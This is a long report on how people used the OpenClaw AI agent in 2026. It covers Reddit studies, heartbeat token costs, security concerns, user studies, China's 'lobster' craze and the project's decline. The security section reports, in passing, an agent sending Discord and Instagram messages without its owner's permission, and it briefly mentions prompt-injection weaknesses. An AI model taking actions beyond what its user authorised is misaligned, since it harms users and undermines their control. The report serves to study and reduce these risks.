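In 44,767 posts, the author also mentioned a consequence of using the agent. The met rate was 76.1% for consequences about time, 67.7% for getting a task done, 34.7% for money and tokens, 29.4% for supervising the agent, and 10.7% for risk.

The large contrast between tasks and risk follows partly from the definitions. A post about a task could report success or failure, but a post counted under risk only if its author reported harm or clearly expected it. Nearly all risk posts should therefore be "not met". The 10.7% counted as "met" may include posts from people who described a danger they had avoided.

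The number of posts is more informative than the met rate here. Money and tokens were the main consequence of using OpenClaw in 6,955 posts, nearly seven times as many as the 1,026 that reported risk. More people may have worried about risk, because the researchers didn't count a worry by itself as a consequence.

Supervision was a more widespread complaint. Its met rate was below half in all six groups, including the otherwise satisfied autonomy group. Users didn't necessarily object to oversight. One was content with the rule "nothing sends without a human", which required only one decision at the end of a job. They were more annoyed when the agent asked again about something they had already approved, or asked in the wrong place. One user ran OpenClaw on a computer without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to approve each step by hand.

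### How reliable are the Reddit figures?

The percentages are shares of posts. The researchers had no stable way to identify who wrote them, so someone who wrote 30 angry comments could count 30 times. People also chose whether to post, and those whose installation worked the first time had no reason to ask for help, which probably makes setup look worse than it was. Posts by enthusiasts and advertisers, such as whoever was promoting Run Lobster, skew the results in a positive direction.

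The labels are a second problem. In a test on 50 posts, the first filter found 78% of the first-person accounts, and 90% of the posts it picked out were such accounts. In a check of 400 posts, GPT-5 mini's "met" or "not met" labels matched the reviewers' decisions 99.4% of the time. But the reviewers could see the model's answer before giving their own, and the team had also used the same posts to refine the model's instructions, which makes the 99.4% weaker evidence that the labels are accurate. Labels for rare values and consequences were less reliable than those for common ones.

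Even if many of the labels were wrong, a gap as large as that between 77.3% and 46.9% would probably remain, but a difference of two or three points might not.

The sample also starts late, on the day after Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw, when the record week for GitHub stars was already ending. So it can show what people thought once they had tried the software, but not what first attracted them in January.

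### The price of 48 heartbeats a day

In the Reddit study, metering and billing had the lowest met rate of the agent's 18 parts, at 35.3%. One user discovered they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day" just to check whether anything was scheduled. Sonnet is one of Anthropic's Claude models, cheaper than Opus.

CoClaw, a website about the software, listed Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens in March 2026. At the developers' figure of 100,000 tokens per heartbeat, the daily cost is:

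48 × 100,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $14.40

That is $432 over 30 days, even if the agent never finds anything to do. Fresh sessions cut this cost sharply, and OpenClaw's documentation describes another setting that limits heartbeats to certain hours. The default interval is also one hour rather than 30 minutes for people who connect to Anthropic by logging in instead of using an API key.

| Setting | Heartbeats a day | Tokens each | Cost a day | Cost over 30 days |
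|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, whole conversation | 48 | 100,000 | $14.40 | $432 |
| The same, but only from 8 a.m. to midnight | 32 | 100,000 | $9.60 | $288 |
| Every hour, whole conversation | 24 | 100,000 | $7.20 | $216 |
| Every 30 minutes, fresh session | 48 | 2,000–5,000 | $0.29–$0.72 | $9–$22 |

These figures are rough. They leave out the model's replies, which are very short when there is nothing to report. A new user's conversation would be far shorter than 100,000 tokens, and people with a flat-rate subscription don't pay per token.

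Caching also changes the price, because a model provider can store text it has already processed and charge less to reuse it. According to slides from UT Austin, reused text costs a tenth of the normal input price, but storing it costs 1.25 to 2 times the normal price. If every heartbeat could reuse the stored conversation, the daily cost would fall from $14.40 to $1.44. But the cheaper kind of storage lasts only five minutes, so the stored text would expire long before the next heartbeat. Storing the conversation again each time would raise the daily cost to $18.

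Notebookcheck, a technology site, describes a real bill of this kind. Each heartbeat sent 120,000 tokens to Claude Opus and cost about $0.75. One user's agent made about 25 of these requests overnight, for $18.75, essentially to check whether it was daytime. At half-hour intervals, 25 heartbeats would take 12 hours. A week of them, at 48 a day, would cost $252, close to the site's estimate of around $250.

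Besides heartbeats, simple requests could be unexpectedly expensive. In the Reddit study, one user's agent sent more than 100,000 input tokens even when the message was only "test". Another used 2.88 million tokens in half an hour to play a YouTube song, change the volume and check an API key's usage. That would cost about $8.64 at Sonnet's input price. According to Notebookcheck, testers at the German magazine c't spent over $100 in a day.

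OpenClaw could also be cheap. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* warns that $50 a day is easy to spend with an expensive model, but says a $10-a-month subscription to MiniMax, a Chinese provider, goes "very far". Many Reddit users who had solved their cost problem did so by switching to a flat-rate plan or running a model at home. One got more use from a $40 monthly GitHub Copilot plan than from $100 worth of Claude accounts. The software itself was free, but a beginner who kept the default settings and chose the best model could easily pay more in a day than a careful user paid in a month.

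### How worried were users about security?

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) looks more closely at risk. It draws on more than 25,000 posts from 13 subreddits about OpenClaw and related subjects, written between January and July 2026. It counts comments separately, which the larger Reddit study did not. Two language models selected 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete problem or concern.

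That is fewer than one post in 150. More than 1% of users may have been worried, because general unease didn't count and most posts were about something else. The language models may also have missed some relevant posts. The researchers checked 300 posts that the combined filter had rejected and found no relevant ones. But if one in 200 of all the rejected posts had been relevant, this check would still have had about a one in five chance of finding none, and the filter would have missed more than 100.

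The figure is higher in the larger study, where roughly a tenth of the 73,093 posts were about a broader set of concerns, namely what the agent could access and who controlled it. Even there, people who mentioned risk mostly described access they had granted or were considering granting, rather than damage. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools".

Akhond and colleagues combined their 162 posts with 180 security reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page and classified the weaknesses people described. They counted 521 in total, as a post could contain several. The largest category, at 35.3%, was access, where agents or outsiders could do more than the owner intended. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Exposure of private information made up 18.4%, and injection, which includes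 prompt injection, made up 16.7%. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit each weakness.

Only 3.5% of the weaknesses involved runaway use of resources, but one case shows why people worried about leaving an agent alone. While its owner slept, the agent got stuck retrying something and used about two million tokens in six hours.

The comments under the 162 posts contained 543 practical suggestions. The most common (27%) was to give the agent less access, for example with a GitHub key that could only propose changes. Another 17% were about isolating the agent from the rest of the computer. One commenter advised "Create your own skills" and warned against trusting anything in the store. Many of these users were discussing how to run OpenClaw with less risk, as Wang and Vo had done, and hadn't necessarily decided against using it.

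### Twenty students and an email to a professor

Reddit users had already chosen to try OpenClaw. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 people use it for the first time. All were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who knew ChatGPT well but had never used an agent like OpenClaw.

In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student used OpenClaw for five tasks, then rated each task from 1 to 5. The researchers provided invented documents and a test email account.

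| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, although sending it was part of the task. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text.

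The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it without permission. They contrast the email with the assignment check, where a mistake could have meant handing in the wrong file. Students didn't ask for much control there, because the agent only recommended a file and they could look at it before submitting. The contrast is convincing, but the email also had the lowest score for success, so some of the lost trust may have come from disappointment with the email itself.

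Smaller actions could be unsettling too. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, which nobody had mentioned.

The students still liked OpenClaw. Afterwards, none refused to use it again, though nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. Of the 20 students, 14 rated it more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier. They gave an average of 4.70 to the statement that it had potential for normal users, and 3.85 to one about hesitating to connect real personal accounts. The students all came from one department and had nothing real at stake, so the averages can't represent the public. But they suggest that people could find OpenClaw both impressive and risky within an hour of first encountering it.

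*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how people give an agent instructions. The researchers connected OpenClaw to Meta's camera glasses, so that a wearer could look at a book and ask the agent to put it in an Amazon basket. Twelve people tried this system, as well as OpenClaw on a phone and the glasses with an AI model that could see but not act. The combined system was 13–37% faster than the alternatives, and participants found the tasks 7–46% less difficult with it. Typing or dictating a description of something in plain view is tedious, so a chat app isn't always the most convenient way to reach an agent.

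Four of the researchers also wore the glasses in daily life, on an average of about 14 days each. They recorded 555 interactions, including looking things up (30%), shopping (19%), saving information (16%) and communicating (14%). These are among the few figures on how often people used an OpenClaw agent for different tasks, but the four users had designed the system, and most OpenClaw users did not use it through glasses.

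### A survey of people who meant to continue

Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. Du recruited them through Credamo, an online survey platform, and online communities for AI and automation tools. The paper doesn't state which countries they lived in. Of the respondents, 53.2% were under 30, 59.2% had a postgraduate degree and 42.2% were students.

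Participants rated 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with three statements for each topic. The average was 3.90 for intention to continue using OpenClaw, 3.92 for how intelligent it seemed and 3.85 for its advantages over other tools. Perceived risk averaged 3.18, privacy concern 3.21 and distrust 2.94. On average, participants were fairly positive, and their ratings for doubts were closer to the middle of the scale.

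Du then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates the relationships among several attitudes at once. In Du's model, people's opinions about the software affect whether they like or distrust it, and those feelings affect their intention to keep using it. Liking the idea of OpenClaw had a coefficient of 0.49, and distrust had a coefficient of –0.22. On the usual interpretation, someone with average distrust whose liking was one standard deviation above average would score about a third of a point higher on the five-point intention scale. An increase of one standard deviation in distrust would lower intention by about 0.15 points.

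| Opinion | Feeling it was linked to | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| It is better than the alternatives | Liking | 0.32 |
| It seems intelligent | Liking | 0.27 |
| It adapts to me | Liking | 0.21 |
| It is risky | Distrust | 0.28 |
| I worry about my personal data | Distrust | 0.24 |
| I can't tell how it reaches its results | Distrust | 0.19 |

In this model, believing that OpenClaw is risky reduces the intention to use it only through distrust, so the effect is 0.28 × –0.22, or about –0.06. The corresponding effect of finding it better than the alternatives is about 0.16. This fits how the students reacted, as they thought OpenClaw was risky but still wanted to use it.

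However, the survey can't establish cause and effect. Each person answered all the questions at the same time, so someone who had already decided to keep using the software might have described it more favourably. Some questions also overlap. "Overall, I like the idea of using OpenClaw" is similar to "I intend to continue using OpenClaw in the future", so a strong link between them is unsurprising.

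Du also didn't measure what people did after the survey. Even those who answered sincerely might have stopped using OpenClaw a week later because of a large bill or a broken update. A person could agree with another of the statements that measured intention, "I plan to use OpenClaw whenever it is appropriate", and never open the program again. Anyone who had ever used OpenClaw could take part, but those who had given up on it were less likely to be reading AI forums and answering questions about it.

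## Did people keep using it?

The people Du surveyed mostly meant to keep using OpenClaw, but nobody seems to have followed a group of users to see who was still running it months later. The next best evidence is the project's totals. Interest fell steeply after March 2026, first in searches and later in new stars, but downloads held up much better, at least until June.

### Raising lobsters

OpenClaw's biggest public craze came in China in March, several weeks after the surge on GitHub. On a Friday afternoon, nearly 1,000 people queued outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen to get the software on their laptops. Fortune (2026) reports that engineers from Tencent's cloud unit helped students, retirees and office workers install it. People also queued at the Beijing headquarters of the search company Baidu on 11 March, and Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster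 fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) shows a "lobster market" outside the building.

Others paid someone to come to their home and set up OpenClaw. Vested Finance's *Why millions of Chinese are obsessing over a lobster* puts the price at 500 yuan, about $70, on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. One seller promised a working assistant within 30 minutes to people who knew nothing about coding. The same article describes a developer who went to three OpenClaw meetups in Shenzhen in one weekend, each with more than 500 people, so companies weren't organising all of the activity.

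Large firms had good reasons to join in, though. Chinese AI companies had spent months undercutting each other on price, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenClaw gave these companies a reason to charge more. Engineers who installed the free program at no charge might therefore have been bringing in customers who would later pay for tokens.

Many companies also released their own versions. Tencent's QClaw and WorkBuddy could take instructions through WeChat, the messaging app most people in China already use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ifanr, a Chinese technology publication, lists ArkClaw from ByteDance, CoPaw from Alibaba, AutoClaw from Zhipu and MiClaw from Xiaomi, among others. It cites an industry count of at least 14 large Chinese firms with such products by April. Local governments in several technology and manufacturing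 centres announced support for the industry, and Notebookcheck's *OpenClaw in China* says subsidies added to the excitement.

*China's OpenClaw craze* (Fang, 2026) gives the largest figure for OpenClaw's use, 20 million monthly active users, reached in a single month. That is ten times Ruan's figure for March and about 80 users for every GitHub star. It could be right only if it includes a huge number of people on Chinese hosted versions, but the installation events and meetups drew hundreds of people each.

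### The joke in Chinese

The original joke, with its English pun and *Doctor Who* references, doesn't work in Chinese. Chinese users kept only the lobster: they called the software *longxia* ("lobster") and said they were *yang longxia* ("raising lobsters") when they used it.

*Longxia* literally means "dragon shrimp", and people often shortened it to "shrimp", so the competition between Chinese companies became *The Hundred Shrimp War* (Tech Buzz China, 2026). Steinberger became the "father of the lobster", as in the title of Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), roughly "The father of the lobster is trapped inside the lobster".

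The English-language joke was about one lobster with a name, a creed and an embarrassing past, while in China everybody could have a lobster, and the humour came from having to look after it. This suited the software, because an agent needed a steady supply of tokens and a lot of teaching. The Chinese joke also worked for people who had never heard of Claude or *Doctor Who*. Notebookcheck describes lobster balloons, lobster hats and plush lobsters in claw machines.

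Some people who left OpenClaw for a rival, Hermes Agent, kept the farming joke going and said they had gone from raising shrimp to raising horses. The horse probably comes from the Chinese name for the fashion house Hermès, *Aimashi*, which contains the character for "horse".

### Restrictions and removals

While local governments were encouraging OpenClaw, China's central government moved in March to keep it off office computers at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks because it was worried about leaked and deleted data. According to Daily.dev's summary of a report by the news site TechCentral, universities banned installation too. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* attributes the regulators' response to complaints from "lobster victims" after the rush to install it.

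These rules may have stopped some people from using OpenClaw at work, but they don't explain why people removed it at home. Huxiu reports that home installation became a profitable sideline for programmers in February and that by April they were advertising home removal. A consultant quoted by Vested Finance was getting more requests to remove OpenClaw than to install it by the time the craze peaked. Nobody seems to have counted the removals. Many of these customers probably couldn't have installed the program themselves, so it isn't surprising that they needed help removing it.

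By September the craze was over. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that the United States now had more running copies than China. Analysts quoted in the article thought people had overestimated the Chinese public's excitement about AI.

### Stars, searches and visits

Huxiu reports that OpenClaw gained 5,900 stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week in the second half of August. The daily figure can't be right for the whole of both months, because it would have brought the total to about 460,000 by the end of March, and the project still had only 388,000 in late August. The figure is close to the average for the five weeks from 26 January, which include the record days.

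The decline is still very large with better figures. OpenClawd, a company with its own OpenClaw platform, reported 250,829 stars on 3 March, and Clawspiral's *State of OpenClaw 2026* (2026) gives 374,000 in late May. Together with GitHub's total for 26 August, these give the following averages:

| Period | New stars a day |
|---|---|
| 26 January to 3 March | 6,100 |
| 3 March to late May | 1,500 |
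| Late May to 26 August | 150 |
| Second half of August | 115 |

Nearly 90% of the stars that OpenClaw gained between early March and late August had arrived by late May. Trendshift's autumn figure of about 80 new stars a day suggests that growth kept slowing after version 2.0.

However, new stars are a poor measure of continuing use because a person can star a project only once. Someone who starred OpenClaw in January and used it every day afterward would not be counted in the August figure. The decline shows that far fewer people were discovering the project, or at least that fewer of them cared enough to bookmark it.

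Other measures of attention also fell. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, a post on a developer's blog, includes a Google Trends chart in which searches peak in mid-March and drop sharply in April. Huxiu reports that visits to OpenClaw fell from a peak of about 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April, and to under 10 million before version 2.0. These figures are presumably monthly. It is unclear whether they all count visits to the GitHub page, because the article describes them that way once and later refers only to visits to OpenClaw.

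The most recent figures come from Plushcap, which tracks what technology companies write about. It found 575 mentions of OpenClaw and related names in the busiest week, but only 33 to 107 a week from 21 September to 18 October. The 107 mentions came from just nine posts, so the apparent recovery in mid-October may be due to one very long article.

### The disagreement over downloads

According to Huxiu, npm downloads peaked at more than 1.5 million a week in mid-March and had long since fallen back to their level before the craze. That peak figure is almost certainly too low. OpenClawd had already reported 1.5 million a week on 3 March. Later that month, The Information, a technology news site, found more than 400,000 downloads in a single day and a record of 500,000. At 400,000 a day, the weekly total would be 2.8 million.

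Downloads then fell in the spring to about half their peak, according to Machine Heart's *Can OpenClaw’s Hype Survive After Downloads Halve and Daily Updates Spark Backlash?*, which draws on a report by The Information. But they had recovered by mid-June, when DepScope, a site that monitors software packages, listed 3,064,463 downloads a week, about twice Huxiu's supposed peak and possibly a record.

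Huxiu may still be right that downloads were much lower by the end of August, though it gives no number. The comparison with the period before the craze is also odd, because the npm package `openclaw` first appeared on 29 January. Any earlier downloads must have been under one of the old names.

OpenClaw's release schedule could explain much of the difference. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, and each gave existing users something new to download. The developers then went nearly seven weeks without a release, starting around mid-July. Huxiu described the collapse the day after that gap ended. With nothing new to download during the gap, downloads would have fallen even if no regular users had left.

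Download counts can also change for reasons unrelated to how many people use a tool. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, which tracks similar tools, reports that daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 million and 46 million one week, then fell straight back. It attributes the jump to automated traffic. Claude Code's weekly downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million when Anthropic began recommending a different installer, with no sign that people were using it less. OpenClaw's June figure could include a similar burst of automated traffic, and its total doesn't count people who used a hosted Chinese version.

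So the claim that downloads collapsed soon after March is wrong. The high figure in June shows that many computers were still fetching the software three months after searches for it had peaked, but it doesn't prove that OpenClaw had kept its users.

### Who was still working on it?

The project released version 2.0 at the end of August. The announcement on the OpenClaw site lists 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 pull requests. That was roughly half of all the pull requests the project had ever accepted. Development was therefore speeding up while stars and visits were falling.

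But a contributor can be an AI agent. On 17 September, Ben Welsh's OpenClaw agent, Kip, which runs on a Raspberry Pi, announced that it had become an official "Clawtributor". *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) describes the agent's first accepted change to the main project, a fix for long names that ran into the next column of a table. Four more of Kip's pull requests were waiting for review.

Kip is also slight evidence that people were still using OpenClaw, since Welsh had evidently kept an agent running and found a use for it. The project was active too. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) documents another release in October, and Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw site that most of the maintainers had day jobs and "still show up".

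Software can lose users while its group of developers stays healthy, because the people who fix it are usually among its most committed users and the last to leave.

### Was it the price?

*OpenClaw Rise and Fall* blames Anthropic for OpenClaw's decline, which it calls "a pricing event". Many users had connected OpenClaw to a Claude subscription, which cost between $20 and $200 a month however much the agent did. The same work could cost more than five times as much through the API, which charges by the token. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside tools such as OpenClaw. It offered them a one-time credit and a discount on prepaid usage, but the post estimates that heavy users' costs rose 10 to 50 times.

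The change clearly hurt. Someone with long conversations and half-hourly heartbeats could now pay more for the heartbeats alone than for the most expensive subscription. According to Huxiu, Steinberger said on a Y Combinator podcast in August that tuning OpenClaw so closely to Anthropic's models had been a strategic mistake.

The timing fits less well, because searches peaked about three weeks before the cut-off. Anthropic had changed its terms in February, which may have put some people off early, but few people searching for OpenClaw in March can have read them. Users also had an alternative, because OpenAI confirmed on the day of the cut-off that ChatGPT subscribers could use their plans with OpenClaw. By June, downloads had recovered, although Anthropic's limits were still in place.

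Anthropic's decision is an even weaker explanation for the decline in China, where the company doesn't officially offer Claude and many people used Chinese models. Capelouto cites a Chinese technology publication that blamed the decline mainly on token costs and the difficulty of setting up OpenClaw.

### Difficult to install, or nothing to do?

Setup can't be the main reason people stopped using the software, since anyone who stopped had already got it working or had paid someone else to. It better explains why others never started. The Chinese companies cut installation to a few minutes in an ordinary graphical program, but ifanr argues that this exposed a harder problem, because most people couldn't think of a job for their new agent that justified leaving a computer on all day.

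This explanation is more convincing. Early users such as Viticci enjoyed tinkering and already had newsletters, scripts and smart lights to connect to the agent. A retiree who had queued at Tencent because everyone was talking about lobsters might have none of these.

Keeping OpenClaw working also took effort. Machine Heart describes updates breaking a setup that had worked the day before. Even Tencent and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which had engineers to fix such problems, hesitated to move beyond a version from early March. Steinberger defended the rapid updates as a response to hundreds of teams looking for security holes. That was a reasonable priority, but it meant users had to either fix their agent often or leave known holes open.

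### The rivals

People who liked what OpenClaw did soon had other ways to get it. By late March, Anthropic's Claude had most of the features that had made OpenClaw exciting in January. It could control a computer, take instructions through Telegram and iMessage, remember earlier jobs and run tasks on a schedule. According to The Information, it needed only a desktop app. By default, it also asked before editing files and worked in a virtual machine, separated from the rest of the computer, which were among the safety measures that careful OpenClaw users had added themselves.

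The free alternative was Hermes Agent, which the AI company Nous Research released in late February. It turns completed tasks into reusable skills, so it should get better at jobs it does often. It collected 95,600 stars in seven weeks, according to *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, and by late August it was gaining nearly 9,000 a week, more than ten times as many as OpenClaw. The comparison slightly favors Hermes Agent because many programmers likely to star OpenClaw had already done so. OpenClaw's developers evidently took the competition seriously, since their documentation now includes a page comparing the two.

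Rivals probably didn't start the decline. In April, searches for Hermes Agent rose by much less than searches for OpenClaw fell, which suggests that most curious people lost interest rather than switched. Later, Hermes Agent and the big companies' products must have attracted many people who might otherwise have tried OpenClaw. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's Codex, which gained its own memory and computer control in April, had 20 million active users by August. Some of them may once have run OpenClaw, and the project would have lost them as users even though they still used an agent.

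### Better software, fewer visitors

Steinberger said on the podcast that another article declaring OpenClaw dead appeared every few weeks, and that one supposed "OpenClaw killer" was only an uninstaller. The software did improve as the hype faded. Version 2.0 was easier to install, could use subscriptions or local models it found on the computer, and had a rebuilt browser app. The developers had delayed it partly to avoid breaking existing setups, which had been one of the main complaints in the spring.

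Better software doesn't automatically bring people back, though, and OpenClaw's growth in stars was still slowing in the autumn. Steinberger admitted on the podcast that he had stopped using it. He had gone from adding features for fun to fixing bugs, handling security problems and answering users, on top of his job at OpenAI.
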